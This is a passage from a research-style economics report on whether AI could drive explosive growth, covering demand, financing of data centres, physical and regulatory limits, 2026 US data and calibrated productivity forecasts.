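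Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributes higher yields to the US budget deficit rather than AI. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he notes that long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and takes this as further evidence that AI had not been driving yields up. But three weeks earlier, Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, had reported that the 10-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points in one day, despite worse inflation figures than expected. Single episodes like these can't show whether AI raises yields, because other news in the same week may also affect them.

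AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects to be richer, because companies compete for savings when they borrow to build data centres. Such a rise would show that AI companies expect high profits, but not that investors expect the whole economy to grow faster.

### Whether anyone would buy the output

If machines take over most work and wages collapse, growth might also stall because too few people can buy what the machines produce. In a widely read essay from February 2026, the research firm Citrini imagined this happening by 2028, with companies replacing office workers, consumers spending less and output turning into "ghost GDP". In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin replied that the income from production has to go to someone. The income that workers lose goes to owners, who can spend it on consumption or on new machines.

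The reply works only if the owners spend it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas examines when they might not. He imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island produces only the 200 units a day that the owners want, although it could produce 10,000.

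Imas turns this into a model in which companies make only what people want to buy. Write b for the spending that doesn't depend on income, and m for the average fraction of income that people spend. Then output is

Y = b/(1 − m)

In his example, workers spend 90% of each additional dollar and owners spend 20%. If labour's share of income is 60%, the share of each additional dollar spent across the economy, m, is 0.62. With spending that doesn't depend on income, b, at 38, output is b/(1 − m), or 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers m to 0.235. It also makes goods cheaper, but b rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

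In Imas's example, output shrinks as soon as the labour share drops below 57%, yet he considers a fall in output unlikely partly because the labour share would have to collapse. His assumption that the money that owners save never pays for anything is more doubtful, and he relaxes it in a second version that includes investment. To keep output at 100, the economy would then have to invest more than half of its output, compared with 15% before. Imas thinks this is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments, so output in this version falls to about 37.

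Machines that can build more machines would be such an investment. In the AK economy above, savers chose to invest 54% of output because investment returned 30% a year. The demand objection is therefore strongest where AI replaces workers without making further investment very profitable. This could happen, for example, if energy or land were scarce, or if the owners wanted nothing that more machines could make.

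Interest rates also help tell the two cases apart. When people want to save more than companies want to invest, interest rates normally fall until investment matches saving. Demand collapses only if rates can't fall far enough, as happened in several countries after the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks had already cut rates to about zero. With 10-year real yields close to 3%, rates currently have plenty of room to fall.

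An economy can also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement and those savings pay for the country's capital. When software lasts longer, programmers at first become more valuable, but the accumulated code eventually competes with them. Wages fall, the young save less, and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, income rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below its starting level, while capital falls by 65%. If the young save a much larger part of their wages, people end up permanently better off.

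This outcome depends on capital coming from wages. Investors who follow the Euler equation would save more as capital became scarce and its return rose. Each period in the model also lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond.

Imas concludes that both mechanisms could slow growth but probably wouldn't reverse it, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would step in before output fell. He favours a national investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's, with shares that people can't sell. Such a fund would support both spending and saving.

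### How companies pay for the build-out

Owners are already investing on a large scale, using earnings, share sales and borrowing. At some large cloud companies, earnings alone no longer cover the investment. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

Borrowing has grown fastest. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and other companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to LSEG data cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion by the end of the year, about two fifths of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026.

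If AI earns less than expected, shareholders lose part of their investment, but companies still have to repay their bonds. Debt used to buy chips is harder to repay because chips lose value quickly. At the rates GATE assumes for failures and falling prices, a chip is worth only about a sixth of its original price after three years, while a bond may have many years left to run. The large cloud companies can repay from their other businesses, but younger AI companies mostly can't.

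Heavy borrowing also affects the rest of the economy. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported in August that real yields in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Higher rates do little to discourage spending on chips. If investors want a 6% return instead of 5%, the amount a chip has to earn each year rises by less than 2%, because most of that amount covers the chip's loss of value. The same change raises the required earnings by about 9% for an ordinary machine and by more for a building that lasts decades. The AI build-out could therefore keep growing while higher rates hold back investment in housing and other industries.

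The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. In its Financial Stability Report, the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment. The Bank also considered share prices stretched on some measures, even after recent falls, and dependent on AI producing the profits investors expect.

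Brooks notes that US companies as a whole are borrowing far less, relative to their saving, than they did during the technology bubble of the early 2000s. That makes a general corporate debt crisis less likely, but it is weak evidence about the AI companies. They rely on outside money to invest ahead of their revenue, so a loss of confidence could cut their spending on chips even while demand for AI was growing.

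## Physical and legal limits on the speed of growth

Even an economy that reinvests everything it produces can grow only as fast as its factories can build more factories. That speed depends on how much existing equipment produces, how long new equipment takes to build and how much energy construction uses. Shortages of land and other resources, along with legal restrictions, could slow growth further.

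### How fast factories can copy themselves

Suppose that an automated factory system produces its own value in new machines and buildings every year, so that the reproduction rate A is 1. If new factories could start work immediately, capital would double in about eight months. But the factories that open today come from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. With a construction delay of τ years and no wear, the growth rate g satisfies

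g = Ae^(−gτ)

| Construction delay | Doubling time if A is 1 | Doubling time if A is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 8 months |

Equipment that is ten times as productive makes growth ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only 2.6 times as fast if there is a two-year delay.

Energy also limits the speed of growth. A solar panel takes time to generate as much energy as its production used. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calls this the energy payback time and puts it at about a year for today's large solar installations, or about 1.6 years when the rest of the electricity system is included. An economy that ran on such a system could not double in less than 13 months, even if nothing else used energy.

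Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wrote this series, which is also the source of the earlier estimate that a fully automated economy could double in under a year. The 79% rate in that estimate compounds continuously, so the economy doubles in about 11 months and grows by about 120% in a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* then adds delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and assumes that mining needs twice as much capital. The doubling time becomes 14 months, or nine months if factories run around the clock. Binder considers this in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including the one in Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 work on an "industrial explosion" for the research organisation Forethought.

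In the detailed calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time at today's operating hours from about 15 months to just over two years. Cost therefore matters somewhat more than *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) suggests when it says that such an increase wouldn't significantly affect growth.

Estimates of faster growth require bolder assumptions. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates doubling times of four to eight months by assuming that production is redesigned for robots. Factories would no longer need offices, and companies would build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine's later years are worth little when the economy doubles every year. Some industries would return to older methods that need less capital. For example, a steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less capital per ton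 than a modern one. The calculation also assumes that permits take no time and that every project matches the fastest construction on record.

The fourth part of the series describes a solar power system that lasts only a year and generates the energy needed to build it in about ten days. When the factories that build it and the delays in the process are included, such a system could double about every 16 days. This limit applies only to energy, and the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder thinks chips and robots might be harder to produce quickly. The one-year estimate is much better supported, because it uses production methods that already exist.

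All these figures describe physical output. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP, because prices would change enormously if machines made everything. So if physical output doubled every year, GDP would not necessarily grow by 100% a year.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy produces too few machines and metals to grow this fast immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. If the economy invests half its output and construction takes six months, energy production takes 4.3 years to double (growth of about 17% a year) and another 2.3 years to double again (about 35% a year). By this measure, growth would stay below the 30% threshold for the first four years even if full automation arrived all at once.

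The simulated economy has about 20 million robots by the fourth year. For comparison, Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. A robot that works nearly around the clock replaces about four workers, so 10 million such robots could do the work of 40 million people.

Chip production is more contentious. Readers of the first part argued that the most advanced chips could hold back growth because their supply chain is long and complicated. Binder replied that chip plants account for a small part of the capital required, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more plants. But if demand doubles every year and a plant takes two years to build, construction has to begin when demand is only a quarter of what it will be when the plant opens. A planner who knows that demand will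 keep doubling can build that early, but a company that risks ending up with an idle plant may not. Binder also acknowledges that his data might hide a shortage of specialised equipment inside a larger industry.

Current supply conditions are far from those in the model. Turbines and transformers, which power plants and grids need, have order backlogs of several years. Binder leaves these backlogs out because they reflect queues, not the time it takes to build the equipment. That is reasonable for long-run growth, but a company that wants to build a power plant now still has to wait. Microsoft's deliveries of data-centre capacity have also been late. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

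### Land and natural resources

Full automation makes labour accumulable, but not land or mineral deposits. Suppose that these fixed resources, R, earn a share φ of income. With machines doing all the work, output is

Y = AK^(1−φ)R^φ

where A again stands for technology. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate g, so g equals the growth of technology plus (1 − φ)g, which gives

g = growth of technology / φ

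If φ is 5%, technology that improves by 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% that the same progress produces in the Solow model with a capital exponent of one third. But growth no longer accelerates unless technological progress speeds up.

If technology stopped improving, growth would slow gradually. With the usual investment share of 25% and depreciation of 5%, capital that grew by 20% a year at first would still grow by 13% a year after it had increased a thousandfold.

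*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites evidence that technology improves by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Annual growth of 20% would then fall to 10% by the time technology had doubled. If technology improved each year by 1% of its starting level, doubling would take a century.

Automated research could make technological progress accelerate despite the fixed resources. When machines do everything, the explosion condition requires only that returns to research exceed φ, and even the low estimate of those returns, one third, is far above 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth can be hyperbolic as long as the inputs that investment can increase have combined returns of at least 0.68, so fixed resources can earn up to 32% of income. In the four-sector model of Davidson,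 Halperin and colleagues, a fixed factor that earns 10% of income raises the threshold for automation in all sectors only from 13% to 14%. The fixed factor weakens the feedback through output, but most of the feedback comes from chip research.

#### When resources are hard to replace

These results assume an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and other inputs, which keeps the resources' share of income constant. If the elasticity σ is below one, resources become a weak link. Starting from a 5% share, unlimited supplies of everything else would multiply output by

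20^(σ/(1−σ))

The ceiling on output is 3.6 times today's level if σ is 0.3, 20 times if it is 0.5, and 160,000 times if it is 0.8. Near the ceiling, output can grow only as fast as the economy finds new resources or uses existing ones more efficiently. A ceiling of 20 times today's output would still allow several years of explosive growth. Output growing by 30% a year would take 11 years to reach it, compared with less than five years to reach a ceiling of 3.6 times.

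The evidence on metals suggests that substitution is fairly easy. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, which would roughly triple the capital needed per ton. Below about 0.1%, the energy needed could rise at least a hundredfold. But aluminium is far more abundant and can replace copper in most electrical equipment, although cables would have to be thicker and motors somewhat larger. Mining is also only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases have little effect on growth.

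Oil is scarcer, and building four times today's capital stock with current methods would use up most of the reserves. Binder finds that replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

Scarce land also affects wages. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, a worker earns what an equivalent machine earns, and adding machines leaves less land for each one. In the 5% model without technical progress, a thousandfold increase in machines cuts wages by 29%. Steady technical progress stops the fall but doesn't bring lasting wage growth, because owners keep adding machines until the gain per machine is gone. Rents keep rising with output, so housing would probably take up a growing share of a worker's wage.

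### Energy and climate

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. About 1.5% of habitable land is built up, which leaves room for almost a hundred times as much built-up land. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, a hundredfold increase would allow about 18 years of growth at 30% a year. They therefore consider it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits will prevent explosive growth this century.

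technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that greater efficiency leads people to use more energy in total, and that tightening thermodynamic constraints rule out explosive growth. There is a real limit here, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 18 terawatts. If it used a hundred times as much and got the energy from nuclear or fossil fuels, the heat alone would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar panels add much less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The limit is therefore serious for an economy a hundred times as large as today's, but it wouldn't prevent the growth that leads there.

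Climate damage could come sooner. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to a standard model of the climate and the economy. In its strongest case, AI raises growth in output per person to 4.1% a year by 2100. With little effort to cut emissions, the planet warms by 4.2°C, and climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's economic benefits. With the best carbon tax, they cancel only about 1%. Explosive growth would give the world much less time to replace fossil fuels, so these percentages may not apply to it.

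### Construction at unprecedented speed

Even if land and energy are plentiful enough, an economy may not be able to put them to use quickly. However, Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and at times reached 15%, so explosive growth requires only twice the highest rate on record. AI could also help with construction.

In an essay, the Foundation for American Innovation replies that China started from a much lower base, and that a person can survive a car that accelerates from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not one that goes from 60 to 600. The comparison with China is better than this suggests, because China grew quickly partly by copying machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, and Binder's automated economy would copy its own. The Foundation also argues that growth this fast would require violating property rights on a massive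 scale and replacing many existing institutions, which is harder to answer.

A company waiting for a permit has less capital tied up than one with a half-finished factory, so it loses little if it applies early enough. But if construction doubled every year, permit applications would too, and Binder's fastest estimates assume that the authorities could process them at that pace.

### Regulation of AI

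Governments could also restrict AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss limits on large training runs, bans on using AI for certain work, and copyright rules that keep developers from using data. Training runs are easy to monitor while they need huge data centres, but better algorithms and chips keep making training cheaper, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They also expect countries to treat advanced AI more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because it could bring military advantage as well as wealth. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it.

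Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself shows how hard it is to contain a valuable technology. From the 1780s it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got around the bans, and Britain had repealed them by the 1840s. Still, the bans lasted for decades, and a long delay could be enough to prevent explosive growth. If output rises a hundredfold over 40 years instead of 18, it grows by only 12% a year.

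A ban on AI in some occupations would create weak links. If the law reserved a quarter of all tasks for people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, AI could still multiply output by eight in the task model. Growth would average 30% a year only if this increase happened within about eight years.

Binder argues that regulation would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because any country that allowed automation would soon be much richer than the rest. In his model, such a country could start with little investment. If investors put 13% of US GDP into a fully automated sector each year, total output would double in about five years. With 0.1% of GDP a year, it would double in about 12 years, because the automated sector soon pays for most of its own growth. However, a small country would also need to import chips and equipment, which the countries that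 make them could refuse to sell. The US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only days after its release. This shows that governments can act quickly, but it is little evidence of whether they could keep restrictions in place for decades.

### How likely the obstacles are to prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu judge nine objections separately, assuming that AI can do most or all human work. They give each of these a 10–33% chance of preventing explosive growth:

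- regulation
- shortages of land, energy or capital
- slow automation
- AI that is too unreliable to use widely
- GDP statistics that miss the growth

They give a 1–10% chance to unexpectedly difficult research, people's preference for human-made goods and services, fundamental physical limits, and the argument that earlier technologies didn't accelerate growth.

They also use history to roughly estimate the chance of a shortage. Growth has become about 30 times as fast since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, population growth, has appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settle on a lower figure because land and energy seem far from running out. The 40% is also weak evidence because it is based on only one past bottleneck.

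If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33–66%, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, describes the odds as perhaps slightly better than even. Erdil and Besiroglu justify their higher range by arguing that the objections are related. For example, AI capable enough to overcome an energy shortage would probably also find ways to build factories faster. This is plausible for engineering problems, but less so for regulation, since more powerful AI could give governments stronger reasons to restrict it.

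## Whether current data show accelerating growth

Each feedback loop should produce some distinct signs in economic statistics well before growth becomes extreme. If machines can replace workers and build more machines, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and machines should become cheaper relative to other goods. If companies invest a growing share of their output in computing power, computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Automated research should raise productivity growth, perhaps long before it changes how income is divided.

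### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus (2021) looked for these signs in US data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* uses "singularity" to mean growth of more than 20% a year, not infinite output. In his model, information technology improves rapidly and replaces other inputs fairly easily. In a simulation with a constant workforce, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth rises beyond the top of his chart after about 70 years.

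In this simulation, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. If A is the efficiency of capital and ε the elasticity of substitution, then

capital's share / labour's share ∝ (AK/L)^((ε−1)/ε)

With ε at 1.25, the exponent is one fifth. If capital's share rises from a third to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's rises eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. That requires effective capital per worker to grow by a factor of 8^5, or about 33,000. On this path, capital's share would rise for decades before growth became extreme.

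Nordhaus applied six tests.

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% is due only around 2100 |
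| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information technology in capital | Up, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Growth hidden by measurement errors | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology | Negative |

Even the two positive results are weak. Housing and measurement problems may explain part of the rise in capital's share, and the share of computers and similar equipment in capital was falling at the end of Nordhaus's data. He also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from the products whose prices fell fastest, which is consistent with Baumol's cost disease. This slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, whereas a shift towards those products would have sped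 it up. His dates come from extending past trends, so they are of little use for predicting what would happen if AI broke those trends.

Trammell and Korinek reported in their 2025 revision that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 did not change its conclusions. One of them had also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found similarly little evidence that machines were starting to drive growth by making more machines.

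### Twelve indicators in 2026

The most recent update is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Trammell works on with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy. As of 1 July 2026, they rated two of their twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. They saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

| Rating | Indicators |
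|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; share of software and research in business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information technology's share of equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The researchers dropped three of Nordhaus's tests, two because the data are hard to obtain and the third because economists can't be sure which way the ratio of capital to output would move. The equation for the capital loop gives this ratio as e/(g + δ), where g is the growth rate. In the economy that invests 25% of its output (e) and loses 5% of its capital a year (δ), the ratio falls from 3.5 years of output at a growth rate of 2.1% to 0.7 years at 30%. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because he measured capital by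 what it can do, and each new computer can do far more than the last.

The new supply-chain measures test the capital loop most directly. They give the share of spending on a product that ends up with owners of capital instead of workers, counting all the product's suppliers. If machines made machines without human help, the share would be 100%. In electronics, it is flat or falling slightly. Falling computer prices would be much weaker evidence, since computers became cheaper for decades without making the whole economy grow faster.

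To rate an indicator, the researchers estimate how it behaved before 2020 and simulate how it might have varied since then if its trend had stopped in 2010. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. Six of the twelve indicators passed the lower threshold, compared with about two expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But an indicator can also pass by continuing an old trend, which is how the researchers describe both of the strong ones. Capital's share was rising long before today's AI, so its rating doesn't show acceleration.

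The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed its rating of real interest rates from neutral to mild in the July version of its assessment, but rates can rise for many reasons besides AI.

### The US economy in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is about 1.1% in three months. Gross domestic income, which measures the same activity by adding up what people and companies earn, grew at an annual rate of 4.4%, so the strong growth probably doesn't reflect an error in one data source.

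A single quarter is still poor evidence of a trend. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025, 0.2% in the fourth and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The first estimate for the third quarter was only 3.4%. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) gives a fourth-quarter estimate of 2.9%, based on partial data.

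Output per hour is a better guide, because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more. It rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The bureau's earlier estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has risen by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, where the effect of machines building machines should appear first, it has risen by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

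Labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector is 52.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Over the past year, output per hour in that sector rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7%.

Labor's share of business output has fallen, as the models predict if machines are replacing workers, but greater market power for large companies would have the same effect. The fall also isn't clearly faster than the earlier trend. At the rate Nordhaus measured, capital's share would take about 70 years to rise from today's 47% to 80%.

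### The boost from building data centres

Building a data centre adds to GDP immediately, whether or not anyone makes good use of it. Investment in AI data centres, chips and networking equipment was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Epoch AI, 2026). Investment in computing infrastructure of all kinds was about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. Over the roughly three years since the boom began, that increase averages about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year.

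Much of this equipment comes from abroad, however. When a US company installs a $30,000 chip made in Asia, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP stays the same. If imports supplied two thirds of the extra spending, the boost to growth would shrink to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

The boost was larger in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports from the first estimate that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37% and investment in software at nearly 10%. Investment in information-processing equipment and investment in software are each roughly 2% of GDP. If investment in all information-processing equipment grew as fast as investment in computers, the two categories would account for about 0.9 of the 3.4 percentage points of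 growth first reported. This figure does not subtract imports, and it includes many purchases unrelated to AI.

The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so it is hard to say how much AI contributes to growth after imports are subtracted. 牛's *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that trade as a whole took 3.2 points off growth in the quarter and attributes part of this to imported AI hardware. Rainey adds that data centres displaced home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3%. On the other hand, rising share prices have made wealthy households richer, and their spending was a main source of consumption growth.

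Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising, as *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment* points out. If AI investment rises from 1% to 1.5% of GDP, it adds half a percentage point to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 1.5%, it adds almost nothing the next year, even though companies are spending more than ever.

Lasting gains have to come from using the finished data centres. Under GATE's assumptions, a new chip has to earn 62.5% of its price in its first year. If a year's AI investment of 0.8% of GDP went entirely into chips that earned this much, it would raise output by about 0.5% the next year. That would be a substantial gain for one year's investment, but nearly all of it would offset the chips' loss of value.

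### From faster tasks to more output

Large gains in individual tasks can shrink a lot on the way to final output, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up become weak links. Suppose that coding takes a third of the work behind a software release, and that the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

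1/(2/3 + 1/9) ≈ 1.29

Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 50%, unless AI also sped up the other steps.

The effect is smaller still for the whole economy. Software is about 2% of GDP, so producing 29% more of it would give a one-time increase in output of roughly 0.6%, or less if few people want the additional programs. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models. AI can therefore greatly change how programmers work without visibly changing national productivity.

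### What GDP misses

GDP might also understate the value AI has already produced. It counts goods and services at the price buyers pay, so a free chatbot adds very little however useful it is. If people use one to answer a legal question instead of paying a lawyer, measured output falls.

AI services also improve so quickly that their output is hard to measure. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy* summarises estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, computing capacity by more than 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000%. These estimates imply that quality-adjusted output per unit of capacity rose about sevenfold each year.

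Statisticians could report very different growth rates from the same facts depending on which prices they use, even when the growing industry is small. Suppose AI services start at 0.1% of GDP, spending on them grows 2.4-fold and their quantity grows 21-fold. At the old prices, the extra output is worth 2% of GDP. At the new prices, which are almost 90% lower, it is worth only 0.2%. The official US method averages the two and would give about 1.1%.

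The higher figures are probably misleading, because people would never have bought 21 times as much at the old prices. Businesses also buy many of these services to produce something else. Nordhaus notes that errors in measuring such purchases don't hide growth, because any real benefit appears as higher productivity in the industries that use them. He found no sign of such gains in his data, and recent productivity figures are only slightly above the long-run average.

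Brynjolfsson has a more optimistic explanation for the modest figures so far. When companies adopt a new technology, they first spend time on reorganisation and training, which statisticians don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore dips and later rises faster, in a J-curve. In February 2026 he argued that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" (Ma's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 2026). The theory is reasonable, but it fits almost any early data because it allows for both low and high productivity growth. In July, Brynjolfsson's own lab still rated productivity growth as neutral.

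### How much warning the data would give

Ordinary statistics might not give much warning if the acceleration began in research. Trammell and Korinek point out that models of this kind predict a sudden change in economic conditions, so the lack of visible effects today can't refute them.

Suppose AI services make up 0.1% of GDP and triple in value every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same. They add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. The first two increases would be easy to miss in data that statisticians can revise by 0.9 points within a month. By the end of the seventh year, AI services would be larger than the rest of the economy.

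The data are more informative about an acceleration that begins with machines building machines. Factories, mines and power plants take time to build, and in Binder's simulation energy production grows by about 17% a year for the first four years after full automation. In the US, electricity generation is growing only slightly faster than usual, factory productivity is flat, and electronics manufacturing depends on workers about as much as before, so this kind of physical expansion has almost certainly not begun there.

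If research drives an acceleration in growth, measurements inside AI companies are likely to show signs of it before GDP does. For example, METR tentatively found that AI models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, a change that would not have shown up in the national accounts.

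## What calibrated models forecast

To make forecasts with a model, economists calibrate it by choosing its numbers from data where they can and by assumption where they can't. Published forecasts of what AI will add to growth over the next decade or so range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to repeated doublings of the whole economy. Most of the disagreement comes from how much work AI takes over by a given date and whether the extra output then feeds back into capital and research.

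### Tasks affected times cost savings

The lowest of the well-known forecasts is Daron Acemoglu's, from his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His method starts from costs. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.1% and can produce 0.1% more with the same resources. Adding up the savings over all tasks gives the rise in total factor productivity, a result that economists call Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu's formula is

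productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

Also in 2024, Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
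| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The gap comes from differences in several inputs, which look moderate individually but which the formula multiplies together. With 60% of tasks exposed instead of 20%, Acemoglu's yearly gain rises from 0.07 to 0.20 percentage points. If half of those tasks are also worth automating, it rises to 0.43, and if the cost saving is also 40%, it rises to 0.64.

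Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate based on the productivity gains that followed earlier technological revolutions. It gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, somewhat more than the task formula gives with their own inputs.

The formula can't produce explosive growth whatever numbers go into it. If AI did all of labour's tasks at no cost, the productivity gain would be 57% with Aghion and Bunel's labour share, or about 4.6% a year over ten years. Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes. It measures only productivity, so it leaves out the capital that a richer economy would build. With that capital included, as in the Solow model, Acemoglu's 0.66% productivity gain would eventually raise output by about 1%.

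Both sets of inputs date from 2024, and AI has changed considerably since. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of workers' tasks, weighted by wages, and that people used it about 10% of the time on those tasks. That is 1.4% of all work, compared with the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected AI to take over in ten years (20% times 23%). The definitions differ a little, but AI would already have reached almost a third of Acemoglu's figure in about a quarter of the time. Adoption of a new technology also usually speeds up before it slows down.

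The cost saving may have changed more. An estimate from conversations with Claude, cited by Korinek and colleagues, implies that AI cuts the cost of a task by about 80%. Using 80% instead of 27% in Acemoglu's formula would triple his result, to 0.2 points a year. The 80% figure is probably too high for work in general, since people turn to AI for the tasks where it helps most, and Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that gain, measured in logarithms. Acemoglu's inputs now look low for a ten-year forecast, but Aghion and Bunel's could still be too high, because they require AI to take over 30% of tasks by 2034.

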